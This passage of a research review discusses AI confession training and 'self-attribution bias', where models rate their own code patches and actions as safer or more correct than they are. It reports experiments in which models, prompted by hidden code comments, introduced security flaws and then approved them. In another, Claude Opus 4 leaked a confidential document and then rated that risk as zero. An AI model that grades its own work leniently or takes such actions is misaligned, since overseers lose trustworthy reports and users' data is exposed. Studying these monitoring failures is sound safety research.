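| The model's own mistakes | 5 points | 11% |

The untrained model did about as badly under pressure as the one trained on its own mistakes, and made errors on 9% of the facts. Chaurasia and colleagues could not explain why supplied mistakes worked so much better. Training on mistakes the model rarely made worked no better than training on ones it made often, which counts against the idea that the model believed its own mistakes and so learned nothing about admitting faults. The researchers conclude that the original method suits auditing a model but not training one that people will use. A removable add-on like the one Dietz and colleagues built would be one way around the problem.

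Models can also confess to things they have not done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four habits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of these admissions may have been true, since models can invent citations without being trained to.

Invented confessions can also be convincing. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model with no implanted habit that confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals, mostly about collecting data and keeping users engaged. The details largely followed from the wording of the question. A detailed confession is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove misconduct.

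### Going easy on one's own work

In many systems, a model is asked to approve its own work without having been trained to confess. A coding agent, for example, may write a code change and then decide whether it is safe to merge. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that the models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn. Every model showed this bias, though not in every task.

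The researchers had the model rate its work in the same response that produced it, in the next turn of the conversation, or in a new conversation where the work appeared in the user's message. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for real software problems and rated how likely they were to be correct. Automated tests then showed which patches worked.

To measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones, they used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating $r$ than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half:

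$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{good}} > r_{\text{bad}}) + \tfrac12 P(r_{\text{good}} = r_{\text{bad}})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Where GPT-5 rated its own patch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Same response | 0.89 |
| Next turn | 0.92 |

GPT-5 thus ranked a faulty patch above a working one about 1% of the time in a new conversation, 11% in the same response and 8% in the next turn. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, $d'$ falls from about 3.3 in a new conversation to 1.7 in the same response and 2.0 in the next turn.

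Adding two points to every rating would not change the AUROC, because the order of the patches would stay the same. The fall in AUROC therefore means that ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones. This may be partly because working patches were already rated near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. Either way, the model is most lenient toward faulty patches, which are the ones a developer most needs it to catch.

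In another experiment, the researchers hid comments in the code that encouraged the model to introduce security flaws, and kept the patches in which it did. In one setting, the bias made models five times more likely to approve such patches. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after it had leaked the document itself. Large shifts in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer.

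Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the harmfulness of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Why a new conversation helps

GPT-5's 0.99 in a new conversation shows that it could recognise the faults in its own patches. Something about having just written them made its judgement worse. If it had overrated its code because it didn't understand the problem, it should have made the same mistake in the new conversation.

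Telling the model that it wrote the code is not enough to cause the bias. When Khullar and colleagues presented code in a new conversation and varied only the stated author, average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10. The bias was also much weaker when a model's turn contained another model's work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared in its own turn. The models therefore seem to respond to having produced the work, perhaps because they recognise it or because they tend to stay consistent with what they have already done, though the experiments don't establish which.

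A developer who tested a self-monitoring system on prepared examples would see almost none of the bias, then deploy a system that is more lenient towards its own work. Prepared examples can also show the opposite bias. When models rated the harmfulness of prepared answers to ethical questions, seven of the ten were harsher on text attributed to themselves.

Wording may matter more when models predict their conduct than when they judge work they have done. The models that Blandfort and Pawar tested understated harmful behaviour much less when asked about AI assistants in general than when asked about themselves.

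In confession training, the model reports on its answer in the same conversation, an arrangement that Khullar and colleagues found to be unreliable. Rewarding honesty may counteract the bias, but they did not test a model trained this way. They also used short, simple tasks, so the size of the bias in long agent sessions is unknown.

A new conversation also helps against jailbreaks because it can leave out the prompt that misled the model. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) describes a defence called self-examination, in which the model receives its own answer as plain text and classifies it as harmful or not. If the answer is classified as harmful, the software replaces it with a refusal. *MTMCS-Bench* reports that, in earlier work, this often reduced the success of attacks to nearly zero. Here the model's judgement directly makes refusals more reliable, because the software acts on it before the user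 sees the answer.

Leaving out the prompt also removes context the reviewer may need. "Yes, the second one would work" looks harmless unless the reviewer knows the question. Including the question restores that context but may also expose the reviewer to the jailbreak. An attacker can also try to get the first model to write an answer that misleads the reviewer.

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) proposes checking earlier. The model pauses at regular intervals while writing, considers whether its text is harmful, and backtracks if it is. This can stop a harmful answer before it is complete, but the model has to judge words in its own turn, where Khullar and colleagues found it more lenient. A system could avoid this by sending each partial answer to a new conversation, which would take more computation. The reviewer in that conversation could be the same model or another one. Both kinds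 of reviewer separated good code from bad equally well on GPT-5's patches.
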